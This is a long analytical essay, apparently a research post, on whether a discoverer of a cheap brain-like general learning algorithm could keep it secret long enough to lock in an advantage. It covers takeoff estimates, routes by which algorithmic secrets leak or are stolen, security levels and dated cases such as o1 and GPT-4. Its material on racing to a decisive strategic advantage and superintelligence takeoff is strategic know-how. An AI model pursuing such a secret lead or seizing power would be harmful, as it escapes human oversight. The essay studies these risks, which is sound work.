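# Could a secret breakthrough in efficient general learning stay secret long enough to matter?

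## The hypothetical breakthrough and the condition a secret lead must meet

An efficient general learning algorithm is a hypothetical machine learning method that would reach human-level ability across domains with far less computing power and data than today's large language models (LLMs) need. LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. Only a few companies, called frontier labs, can afford to train the most capable ones. Nobody has found a method that matches LLMs at a much lower cost, but some researchers expect one, and whoever found it first would have reasons to keep it secret. How much the secrecy would matter depends on how fast the finder could build and use the system, and on how fast others could follow.

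### The brain as existence proof

The case for such an algorithm starts from how little data people need to learn. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. Patel doubts that evolution did the missing training, because the genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model (the numbers that training adjusts) take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning, and that each person still has to do the learning.

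Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes the argument furthest. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects what he calls brain-like AGI: artificial general intelligence built on the learning principles of the human brain. He puts most weight on the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as one more-or-less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. That single design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are toys. A correct and complete theory, Byrnes argues, would also be a working program, so a very powerful learning algorithm is waiting for someone to work it out. (He hopes that people keep failing until they know how to make the result safe.)

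He also thinks this algorithm is fundamentally different from an LLM. An LLM gains capability quickly by imitating human text, but imitation has a natural ceiling near what humans already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but Byrnes does not believe that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same. He prefers to compare the algorithm to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system reaches human level slowly, but there is no particular reason for its progress to stop there.

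### How cheap, and how fast

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming graphics card, and a thousand times less computation than LLM training used in 2022. The hardware guess comes from his earlier *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through the brain's synapses per second. Byrnes lowers the top of the range to 10^14 and counts one arithmetic operation per signal, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. The result, at most 10^14 operations per second, is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 that an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card can perform. He thinks the true requirement is far lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not have to simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate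 every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He therefore divides the estimate by about 100, but admits that he doesn't justify that number.

That calculation is for running a finished system. For training, he again reasons from people, noting that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky had put the same ratio at several hundred million by extrapolating from language models. Hardware that can run the system is also enough to train it only if the brain's ratio carries over.

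A single RTX 4090 would be too slow to be practical. The research group Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, and one card running at full speed would need more than seven years to do a thousandth of that. Byrnes himself expects researchers to use perhaps ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and finish a run in a couple of weeks.

Byrnes's estimates of labour and time matter more to whether a lead could stay secret. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the point where the new method looks irrelevant to general intelligence and the point where it yields superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. The same stretch takes millions of person-years, he says, in *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes LLMs are the path to superintelligence. He expects the stretch to last 0 to 2 years, and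 at the low end one training run crosses both thresholds within a week. He says this will begin in "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows.

Byrnes starts counting the two years late, though. He believes most of the work comes earlier, while the method still does nothing that LLMs can't do and attracts a few enthusiasts at most. A team could hold the central idea for a long time before the two years begin.

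### Reasons for doubt

The first objection is that language models may reach superintelligence before anyone reverse-engineers the cortex. Byrnes flatly denies that they will ever scale that far. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he withdrew the word "plateau" and admitted that he would have been surprised by what LLMs can now do. But he still holds that they cannot keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years, because what they work out in use does not become part of their trained parameters. Shapira, whose programming had recently been mostly taken over by coding agents, thought the existing approach might leave little for a successor to do. If Shapira is right, an efficient algorithm could still be found later, perhaps by LLMs. Patel describes roughly this as the labs' plan, which is to automate AI research first and let the automated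 researchers solve the problem of learning from less data. The secret would then begin inside a frontier lab whose rivals also have strong AI.

A second line of criticism accepts the new method but disputes how quickly it would lead to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He says the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet the field needed years of work to get from that core to today's models. He expects weak and inefficient versions of any new method to come first, on big clusters and probably in combination with LLMs. He also expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have used far more hardware to automate large parts of AI research. He draws the opposite conclusion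 from the board games, because programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go.

Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain may combine some twenty separate innovations that researchers would have to find one at a time. Byrnes replies that half-finished versions will look unimpressive next to LLMs, so progress will be visible only for a short time. The two sides disagree mainly about whether intermediate versions would be good enough for anyone to notice, and less about whether they would exist. Greenblatt puts about a 3% chance on a small team with less than 32 H100s' worth of hardware going from unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group builds powerful AI. That is a narrower event than a secret lead, which could unfold over a year or two and on more chips.

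*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of the data gap between humans and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has had nearly two decades of preparation. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) removed the visual cues that help people recognize ladders and monsters in a platform video game, human players' completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to the brain's size and its apparent use of a learned model of the world for planning, and notes that such techniques usually save data by using more computation.

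Patel argues that model size explains only a small part of the gap. The standard formula for LLM performance adds an error term that shrinks with model size to another that shrinks with data. An infinitely large model would remove only the first term, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten, while the gap is a factor of thousands or millions. He and Byrnes both note that blind and deaf people reach full general intelligence on much less sensory input, which counts against rich sensory experience as the explanation. Size and sensory data therefore don't explain the gap on their own, but inherited expectations and planning might explain the rest. The gap looks like weak evidence either way, and Byrnes says he bases his low hardware estimate mainly on how much computing the brain does.

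That estimate has its own problems. One commenter on Byrnes's hardware post objects that a gaming card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix arithmetic, while the brain's signals are sparse. Byrnes also reports criticism from Jacob Cannell, who thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. Byrnes later raised his own figure for what an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, more than the 16 gigabytes of card memory he had assumed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches a figure close to Cannell's, at least a thousand times the best consumer card. A data-efficient method could still need expensive hardware. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, for example, proposes getting human-like learning from extremely oversized networks.

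The record of machine learning gives a last reason for caution. Nearly all LLMs use one network design, the transformer. Several later designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially beating it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay infers that these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the bottleneck may lie in the approach they all share, which is also Byrnes's view. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments, which removed key innovations one at a time, accounted for less than a factor of 10. MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper explains that most of the gain comes from techniques whose benefit grows with computing power. This pattern is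 discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a breakthrough on a desktop machine, but it describes one family of methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts it as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

None of this rules the algorithm out. The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, though the method may be complex or need a lot of computing power on silicon chips.

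### Why cheap hardware makes knowledge the bottleneck

With LLMs, a rival who learns a lab's methods still needs a data centre. Chips therefore limit who can compete, and governments can find out where the big clusters are. A method that didn't need a data centre would remove that limit. Byrnes expects that once such a method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence. His 2023 post mentions 130,000 RTX 4090s sold, apparently mostly to individuals, so other potential builders already have the hardware and lack only the idea.

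If the method actually needs a thousand cards, as Cannell thinks, hobbyists could not run it, but many companies and governments still could if they knew how. Secrecy would matter much less if the method needed frontier-scale clusters, since a rival could then learn the idea and still be unable to use it.

### The condition

Two clocks start on the day of the discovery.

| Clock | First stretch | Second stretch | It stops when |
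|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Building time: from the idea to a system that matters strategically | Conversion time: from that system to power that rivals cannot undo | The advantage is locked in |
| Rival | Secrecy duration: from the discovery until a capable rival has the idea, by any route | Catch-up time: from having the idea to an equally capable system | The rival has drawn level |

A secret lead suffices if the discoverer's clock stops first, or at the same moment:

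**secrecy duration + catch-up time ≥ building time + conversion time**

The rival in the formula is whichever one catches up first. The secret has failed once a single competitor has the idea and can build it, even if no other competitor does. It makes no difference whether that competitor stole the idea, heard it from a former employee or came up with it independently.

If the system takes little work to build, both the discoverer's building time and a rival's catch-up time are shorter. If 30 person-years is enough for the discoverer, something similar is probably enough for a rival who has the full idea, and perhaps less, because the rival knows that it works. If the two times are equal, they cancel in the inequality, and the secret only has to last as long as the conversion takes. A discoverer who has already built the system when the idea gets out is better placed than this may suggest,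 because the years spent building count towards the life of the secret.

Secrecy also slows the discoverer down. Byrnes's hardware estimate is for the method as it would be three years after it became widely known, and he notes that refining it would take longer if only a few people knew about it. The discoverer's first version may therefore be slower and need more chips than the one everybody could eventually run. Caution would add further delay. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, a deliberately slow and careful takeoff (the passage from an unimpressive method to superintelligence) requires excellent secrecy and one group far in front that uses its lead for testing. Byrnes thinks this could realistically add months, not years.

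How long the conversion takes depends on what the discoverer wants. The most extreme goal is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination. A lead can also matter for much smaller goals. A company might want a market position that later competitors can't take from it, and a government might want an intelligence advantage that lasts even after the other side discovers it. A worried research team might only want enough time to run safety tests before anyone else trains the same kind of system. The same period of secrecy could therefore be long enough for one discoverer and much too short for another.

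## How a secret algorithm reaches rivals

The discoverer of an efficient general learning algorithm has to hide that the breakthrough exists, what it can do, and how it works. The period of secrecy ends only when a rival learns how it works. A rival who has only heard that somebody succeeded can't build the algorithm yet, but will probably search much harder for it.

A research director may prefer to fund safer projects while the search for a new learning method looks like a gamble that has failed for decades. That changes when the director learns that a competitor has found one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first man did. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several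 labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Performance details also help rivals narrow their search. If they learn that the system mastered a profession in two weeks on ten chips, they can drop every approach that needs a data centre.

The first secret is already partly out, because everyone knows that brains learn efficiently. That hasn't been enough, since it doesn't show whether anyone can copy the method with present-day tools. But *Foom & Doom 1* points to some 100,000 papers that describe the brain's workings in great detail, and Byrnes expects researchers to take the remaining tricks from them quickly once they understand the broad outline. A rival who learned only the outline of a brain-like method could therefore find much of the rest in published papers.

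A rival can find the method independently, get it through a leak or theft, work it out from a product's behaviour, or learn it because the discoverer chooses to release it.

### Leaks and theft

In July 2026 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which it calls the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. The researchers consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. The report lists 44 attack vectors (distinct ways for an outsider to get an insight) in nine categories, including software intrusion, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of employees. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The other six are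 new, mainly because people can communicate an idea from memory, which they can't do with a file of weights.

Four properties affect how easily an insight gets out. The first is size, since a small idea is easier to take than a large engineering system. The second is access, since each additional person who needs the idea for their work could leak it. The third is the medium, since an idea needs different protection depending on whether it exists in code, in documents or only in somebody's head. The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from a system's behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect what a thief gains: transferability, or whether the idea works across many kinds of system, and shelf life, which ends when the idea becomes obsolete or somebody else discovers it.

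An efficient general learning algorithm would be hard to protect. It would transfer to almost anything, and if Byrnes is right that its core is simple, it would also be small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism. Workshop participants thought an idea of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

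A rival can learn an idea in a conversation and still need time to build a working system. Greenblatt's imagined 30-page guide to modern LLMs would have left its readers with years of work. In the inequality, such a leak ends the secrecy duration and begins a long catch-up time. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's innovations would need a new training run of perhaps three months, plus experiments to learn what works. Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks per run would make that delay much shorter.

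The experts worried most about people. They considered employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences a major risk that technical controls alone could not address. They also rated several routes as feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because these routes depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

These judgements about what an attacker could do give good reason to think an idea is hard to contain, but they don't establish a yearly leak rate. The panel consisted mostly of security specialists, with one participant listed under AI research.

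It does describe what better protection would require. Each of its five security levels is meant to stop attackers of a certain strength, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Opponent it should stop | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Small; teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
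| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Noticeable: formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state service, with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Heavy: strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places, review of publications |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Severe: no remote work on the insights, housing on site, nobody in two top compartments |

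The most capable states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year, so a discoverer noticed by such a state should expect one. The secure buildings and staff vetting needed for level-5 security can take years to arrange, possibly with government help. A discoverer who starts preparing on the day of the discovery will have weaker protection for a long time.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the burden of secrecy with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how her company's secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, she gets a summary through her manager. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, two researchers write a summary inside a secure area, a security officer checks it, and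 the answer is carried to her building on a storage device under a two-person rule. Experts who favoured such measures didn't dispute that they are expensive, but disagreed with the sceptics about whether a given secret justifies the expense.

Compartmentalization also works best when a secret can be split into parts. A company can divide a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code among several teams so that nobody has all of it. If the breakthrough is one compact idea, everyone who develops it probably has to know it, and the company can protect it only by keeping that group small.

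Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged that AI companies' algorithmic secrets were poorly secured and could easily cross borders, and that protecting them had probably received less attention than protecting model weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that breakthrough insights rarely stay within one institution or country because researchers move between employers. It also cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of the company's internal AI development.

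Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies don't have that much "secret sauce", because open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) are not far behind despite less computing power and worse data. The gap could be narrow because good ideas leak quickly, or because the leading labs had few ideas that others lacked. If the second is true, today's small gap is weak evidence about how long a real breakthrough would stay secret.

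### What a product gives away

Customers see a system's answers, its speed and its price. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from benchmark results or response times, but that a subtle training trick can be practically invisible. They cite the reasoning model as an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

Rivals can also train their own models on a product's answers, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold, but not eliminate it. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics test AIME, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters distilled from it scored 28.9%.

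Training a copy on an efficient learner's answers, known as distillation, would pass on some of what the system already knows but not its ability to learn the next subject from very little data. Epoch AI sees a similar limit with today's reasoning models, which usually need large amounts of their own trial and error to become good across many tasks. A product therefore mostly reveals the first two secrets, that the breakthrough exists and what it can do, but it also gives every competitor a reason to pursue the third.

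The discoverer can close this route by selling nothing, and Byrnes thinks this is likely. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that developers whose method needs little computing power would feel little pressure to earn money early, so their engineers could improve the system instead of preparing it for customers. His central guess is that superintelligence arrives before anyone deploys the new kind of AI.

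### Deliberate disclosure

Some discoverers would publish. Byrnes believes that progress toward AGI comes mainly from researchers who experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online. Since he also expects the method to look unimpressive for most of its development, the central idea may be public before anyone realizes what it can do. The discoverer would then be hiding only the last few steps and which obscure paper mattered.

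Barnett and Scher observe that companies increasingly keep algorithmic insights out of the literature for commercial reasons, and they suggest that governments may have to restrict publication of the most dangerous ones. They list the Invention Secrecy Act and the "born secret" doctrine as American precedents to study.

A discoverer who worries about safety has reasons both to disclose the method and to keep it secret. Byrnes expects that takeoff would be even sharper if others learned how the method works, which would leave no time for precautions. But secrecy would rule out public risk assessments and widespread work on making the system safe. Telling only a regulator or a few outside safety researchers might be a sensible compromise, though it would increase the number of people who could leak the method.

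### Adding up the routes

A simple model helps to show how these routes combine. Suppose that each one has a constant yearly rate at which it delivers the method to a capable rival. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in a year. If the routes operate independently, their rates add up to a total, λ, and the chance that the secret survives for *t* years is

**e^(−λt)**

The median secrecy duration, after which half of such secrets are no longer secret, is 0.693 divided by λ. The numbers in this example are invented.

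| Route | Yearly rate with nothing on sale | Yearly rate with a product on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Leaks and theft | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Inference from the product | 0 | 0.3 |
| Deliberate disclosure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **0.6** | **2.0** |
| Median secrecy duration | about 14 months | about 4 months |
| Chance of lasting two years | 30% | 2% |

The launch adds 1.4 to the total. Only 0.3 of that comes from people who study the product. The rest comes from rivals who now know what to look for and will either search for the method themselves or try to steal it. A discoverer who waits a year before selling anything has a 55% chance of still having the secret on launch day and a 7% chance a year later.

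The leak rate depends on how many people know the secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* proposed a model in which each conspirator has a small, constant chance of giving the plot away, by accident or on purpose. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives the leak rate for *N* people as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is one person's chance per unit of time. When this rate is small, it is close to *N* times *p*. Only people who know enough about the secret count towards *N*, so a cleaner or an accountant may not count.

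If *p* is 1% a year, another invented figure, 30 people who know the method produce the leak rate of 0.3 a year in the table. With 300 people, the rate rises to about 3 a year, and the median secrecy duration falls below three months even with nothing on sale. Cutting the group to five would raise the median to about two years. Preventing every leak would raise it to only 28 months, because the discoverer would still face rediscovery and disclosure. The conspiracy model also counts a secret as lost only when the plot is exposed, but a secret algorithm can reach a rival without the public ever hearing of it.

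A breakthrough that works is a strong reason to hire, and a constant leak rate is misleading when the group grows. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a formula in the original conspiracy paper that held only for a constant number of people. When the number changes, the risk has to be added up over time. With the same 1% per person, a team that stays at five people has about a 90% chance of getting through two years without a leak. If it starts with five and hires 50 people a year, all of whom learn the method, the chance is 33%.

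The model also assumes that a secret that has survived for five years is as likely to fail next month as a new one. That would be reasonable if the rate were known, but nobody knows it. Suppose the true total rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.1 per year. The average is still 0.6, but the chance of lasting two years is 46% instead of 30%, because a secret with the low rate will probably last that long. If the secret does last two years, the discoverer should be 88% confident that the rate is the low one.

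However, years with no sign that a rival has the algorithm are weaker evidence that it stayed secret than they seem, because the discoverer may not notice that secrecy has failed. Anyone who stole the algorithm or found it independently would have good reason to keep quiet.

The routes also affect each other. A rumour that reveals only that the breakthrough exists can suddenly raise the rate of rediscovery, so the actual risk would come in jumps. A random yearly rate also describes disclosure poorly, because disclosure is a decision, often tied to a date such as a conference deadline or a product launch.

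Finally, the leak has to reach someone who can use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is little use to a thief without enough computing power, data and engineering talent, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. A method that ran on a few gaming graphics cards would lose most of that protection.

### How soon would someone else find it?

The rediscovery rate is the hardest entry in the table to defend. One way to approach it is through the popular objection that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes associates this objection with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and partly agrees, because technologies with extreme profit potential seldom have a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. He lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the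 original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He adds that some simple answers are hard to find. Causal inference, for example, confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it an elegant framework.

If Byrnes is right and somebody eventually finds the algorithm, the long failure before then would be evidence about how long a second finder would need. If researchers had searched with constant effort for 30 years and found the method once, a crude estimate of the rate would be one discovery every 30 years. The median wait for the next discovery would then be about 21 years, which is longer than almost any plan would need the secret to last.

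Effort in AI has grown enormously, though, so recent years should count for more. If effort had doubled every five years, all the work ever done would equal only about seven years at the present pace. One success in seven years is a rate of 0.14 per year, which would lower the median wait to five years. But that may be too short if nearly all of the new money has gone into LLMs rather than the kind of research that would find the alternative.

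The estimated wait would be much shorter if something new had made the algorithm findable, such as a better map of the cortex that supplied a missing fact, or chips cheap enough for the right experiment. The earlier decades would then provide almost no evidence about the rate of discovery, because nobody could have succeeded in them. If the first team succeeds one year after the missing piece appears, the same crude method gives a rate of one discovery a year and a median wait of eight months for the next. Several other groups may already be close to finding the algorithm.

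Wheeled suitcases belong to the first case, since wheels and suitcases had both existed for a very long time. The discoverer of a learning algorithm could make an informed guess about which case applies. If the decisive step used a result published two years ago, other people have read it too, and if groups doing similar work keep publishing pieces of the answer, they are probably working towards the same result. When a problem is solved after decades of failure, a recent change may well have made the solution possible. A discoverer would be unwise to rely on the 21-year figure without ruling that out.

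AI systems that do research could be such a change. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the boost that frontier labs get from using AI in their own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. The labs with the most computing power can run the most of these systems, so the rivals who are already strongest would get the boost first.

If automated researchers multiplied the search effort by five, the rediscovery rate in the example would rise from 0.2 to 1.0. This would bring the total rate to 1.4 and the median secrecy duration to about six months, even without a product or additional leak. A rumour would also become more dangerous, because a lab could redirect thousands of automated researchers to the problem much faster than it could hire people. If several labs' systems have learned from the same literature, they may try similar ideas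 in a similar order, so rediscoveries could come close together.

Byrnes disagrees with the premise, predicting in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs will help to find the new method only in the way that programming libraries and search engines do. If he is right, the human rate of rediscovery is still the right starting point. But his prediction is about who makes the original discovery, and finding the method again is easier once rivals know that it exists and roughly what it can do. Systems too weak to invent it might still be good at filling in the details.

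Automation would make some leaks less likely and others more likely. A discoverer who can hand much of the development to AI systems needs to tell fewer people about the method. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants and research systems with broad access may show protected information to employees who aren't authorized to see it. Their level 4 bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A small team that followed this rule and had no powerful models of its own would lose some of the help that had let it stay small.

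## How long secrets in machine learning have lasted

Outsiders know roughly when AI companies first achieved a few important results, when they released them and when a rival matched them. These dates are better evidence than the previous section's invented leak rates, but they are few, and some rest on one person's account.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

In the Redwood Research essay *How useful is the information you get*, Buck doubts whether AI companies have much "secret sauce", but says that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and its developer trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct result. Buck counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

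November 2023 is also when the name Q* reached the press. OpenAI must have started the work earlier, so it hid the method for more than ten months. But from that month, its rivals knew of a rumour of progress on mathematical reasoning. The ten months are therefore how long OpenAI kept the method secret after its existence had leaked. How long OpenAI had hidden its existence before that is unknown.

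The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper that explained the training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model (one available only through its developer) with the same score. That interval goes back to the month o1-preview was released. Whether R1 had caught up depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, counts R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but says it had not caught up.

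About 14 months passed between the first rumour and the point when a rival had a working model and a public recipe. Those 14 months are the inequality's secrecy duration and catch-up time added together, and the public dates don't show where one ended and the other began. If DeepSeek's researchers got the idea from o1-preview, the secret lasted at least ten months and copying it took four. If they started work in early 2024 because of the Q* rumour, they may have had the idea within a few months and spent the rest of the year making it work. The total is the same either way, but the split would matter a great deal for a method that is quick to build, because then little besides secrecy protects the discoverer.

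Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the technique. If so, the company had a bigger lead than it realized. A discoverer who makes that mistake could release early and give away a secret nobody else was close to finding.

### Other dated cases

Buck says that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) Epoch AI dates the release to 14 March 2023, so pretraining ended around August 2022. GPT-4 was still unfinished during those months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that companies spend months on safety testing, evaluation and refinement before releasing any major model. But OpenAI's staff could see what the model could do months before most of their competitors could.

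On WeirdML, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from March 2024, scored well above GPT-4, so a rival had a better model at most 19 months after GPT-4 finished pretraining. But GPT-4's training run was unusually large and expensive, so a rival who knew exactly how OpenAI had built it would still have needed the chips.

The Chinchilla scaling laws are closer to a pure idea. They describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training text, and anyone who trains a large model can save money by following them. DeepMind published them in 2022. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them by then. He doesn't say for how long, so we can't tell how long the secret lasted. The case does show that at least three leading companies can have a finding before the public learns of it.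 DeepMind could not have gained much over those two rivals by keeping the laws secret.

Buck thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish them. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at computer attacks, but published evaluation results a month after its own staff began to use it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the simulated multi-step attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, both models jumped in capability in April 2026. OpenAI can hardly have copied Mythos Preview that quickly, so it must already have been on the way to the same capability.

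| Result | Earliest known date | Release | Hidden before release | From release to a rival's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning method | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months or more | About 4 months |
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | A year at most for a closed rival, more than a year for an open one |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A month before Anthropic published its results | Results only, spring 2026 | About 1 month | Weeks, on one test |
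| Chinchilla scaling laws | Unknown | 2022 | Unknown | None: rivals already knew |

A more recent episode involved a discovery made with a secret model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One of the papers describes a new theoretical attack. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that the company found the results with unreleased Claude models, and that at least one outside cryptographer read them before publication. Rumours had already been spreading for two weeks, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), and some people on social media falsely claimed that the widely used RSA encryption had been broken.

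Word got out that Anthropic had a result, but the RSA rumour was badly wrong about what it was. A competitor who acted on it would have wasted its time. The papers explain the mathematics but not how Anthropic trained the model that found it, which is the secret a rival lab would most want. The result's existence stayed secret for only two weeks, but Anthropic was about to publish and had shared the result with reviewers, so the case is weak evidence about a group that means to tell nobody.

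### How far behind the followers are

Individual cases are rare. A possible substitute is the time open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier, which several groups measure every few months. Epoch, AISI, Raschka and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have all published such figures. Epoch's newest figure for computer attacks is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

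| Measured by | Date | Test | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
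| Barry | October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Amazon Ergo (best US open model) | 6 months |

Some of the spread comes from differences in method. For its May figure, Epoch took the best open model on each day and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It re-estimated all scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those rounds. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

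AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer such simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Epoch uses different tests, so Barry's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

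Public benchmarks probably flatter open models, whose developers seem to tune them harder for the tests everyone can see. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Three or four months would then be more like six to eight, which is near the figures from CAISI and Barry. (The private results have a problem of their own: outside companies often run the open models, and may run them badly.)

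The direction of the comparison matters even more. Raschka starts on the day of an open release and counts back to the first closed model with the same score. By that method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* starts from GPT-4 and counts forward to the first open model that matched it, which was also Llama 3.1 405B, more than a year later. The two used different tests, but both figures can be right, because open developers may produce nothing comparable for a long time and then overtake several old models at once. A discoverer wants to know how long an advantage will last from the day it begins, so the forward count is the relevant one, but hardly anyone publishes it.

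### From capability lag to secrecy duration

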